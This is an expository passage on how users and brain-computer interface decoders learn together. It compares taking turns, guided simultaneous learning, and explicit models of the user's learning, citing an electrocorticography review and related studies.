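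The user and decoder can learn in larger steps if they take turns. With both rates at 1.2, a turn by the user followed by a turn by the decoder multiplies the error by 0.04, whereas simultaneous learning makes it grow. *Brain computer interface learning for systems based on electrocorticography*, a review of interfaces that include electrodes on the brain's surface, describes a version of this turn-taking. The user practised with a constant decoder for about 15 minutes, or 100 trials. For the next 15 minutes, the user kept attempting movements in the same way to provide consistent data for recalibration.

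Users may be unable to follow the instruction to stay consistent. In the reaching experiments, people kept adapting to a clamped cursor even when they knew that they should ignore it. If users can't stop learning on request, the user and the system are again learning at the same time. *A Human-Machine Joint Learning Framework to Boost Endogenous BCI Training* (2023) accepts simultaneous learning and tries to guide the user towards brain signals that the decoder can tell apart.

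An explicit model can also represent simultaneous learning, and is the only one of the three approaches that predicts what the user will believe next. It needs the most data, and its errors are harder to notice. Tian and colleagues warn that if a person plans short-sightedly, the transformer will learn parameters that compensate for this, and the robot may then influence the person in unintended ways. They also fitted one average rule to everyone. A designer could compare the model's predictions with each new user's first few minutes of practice, and fall back on slow updates if that user doesn't learn as predicted.
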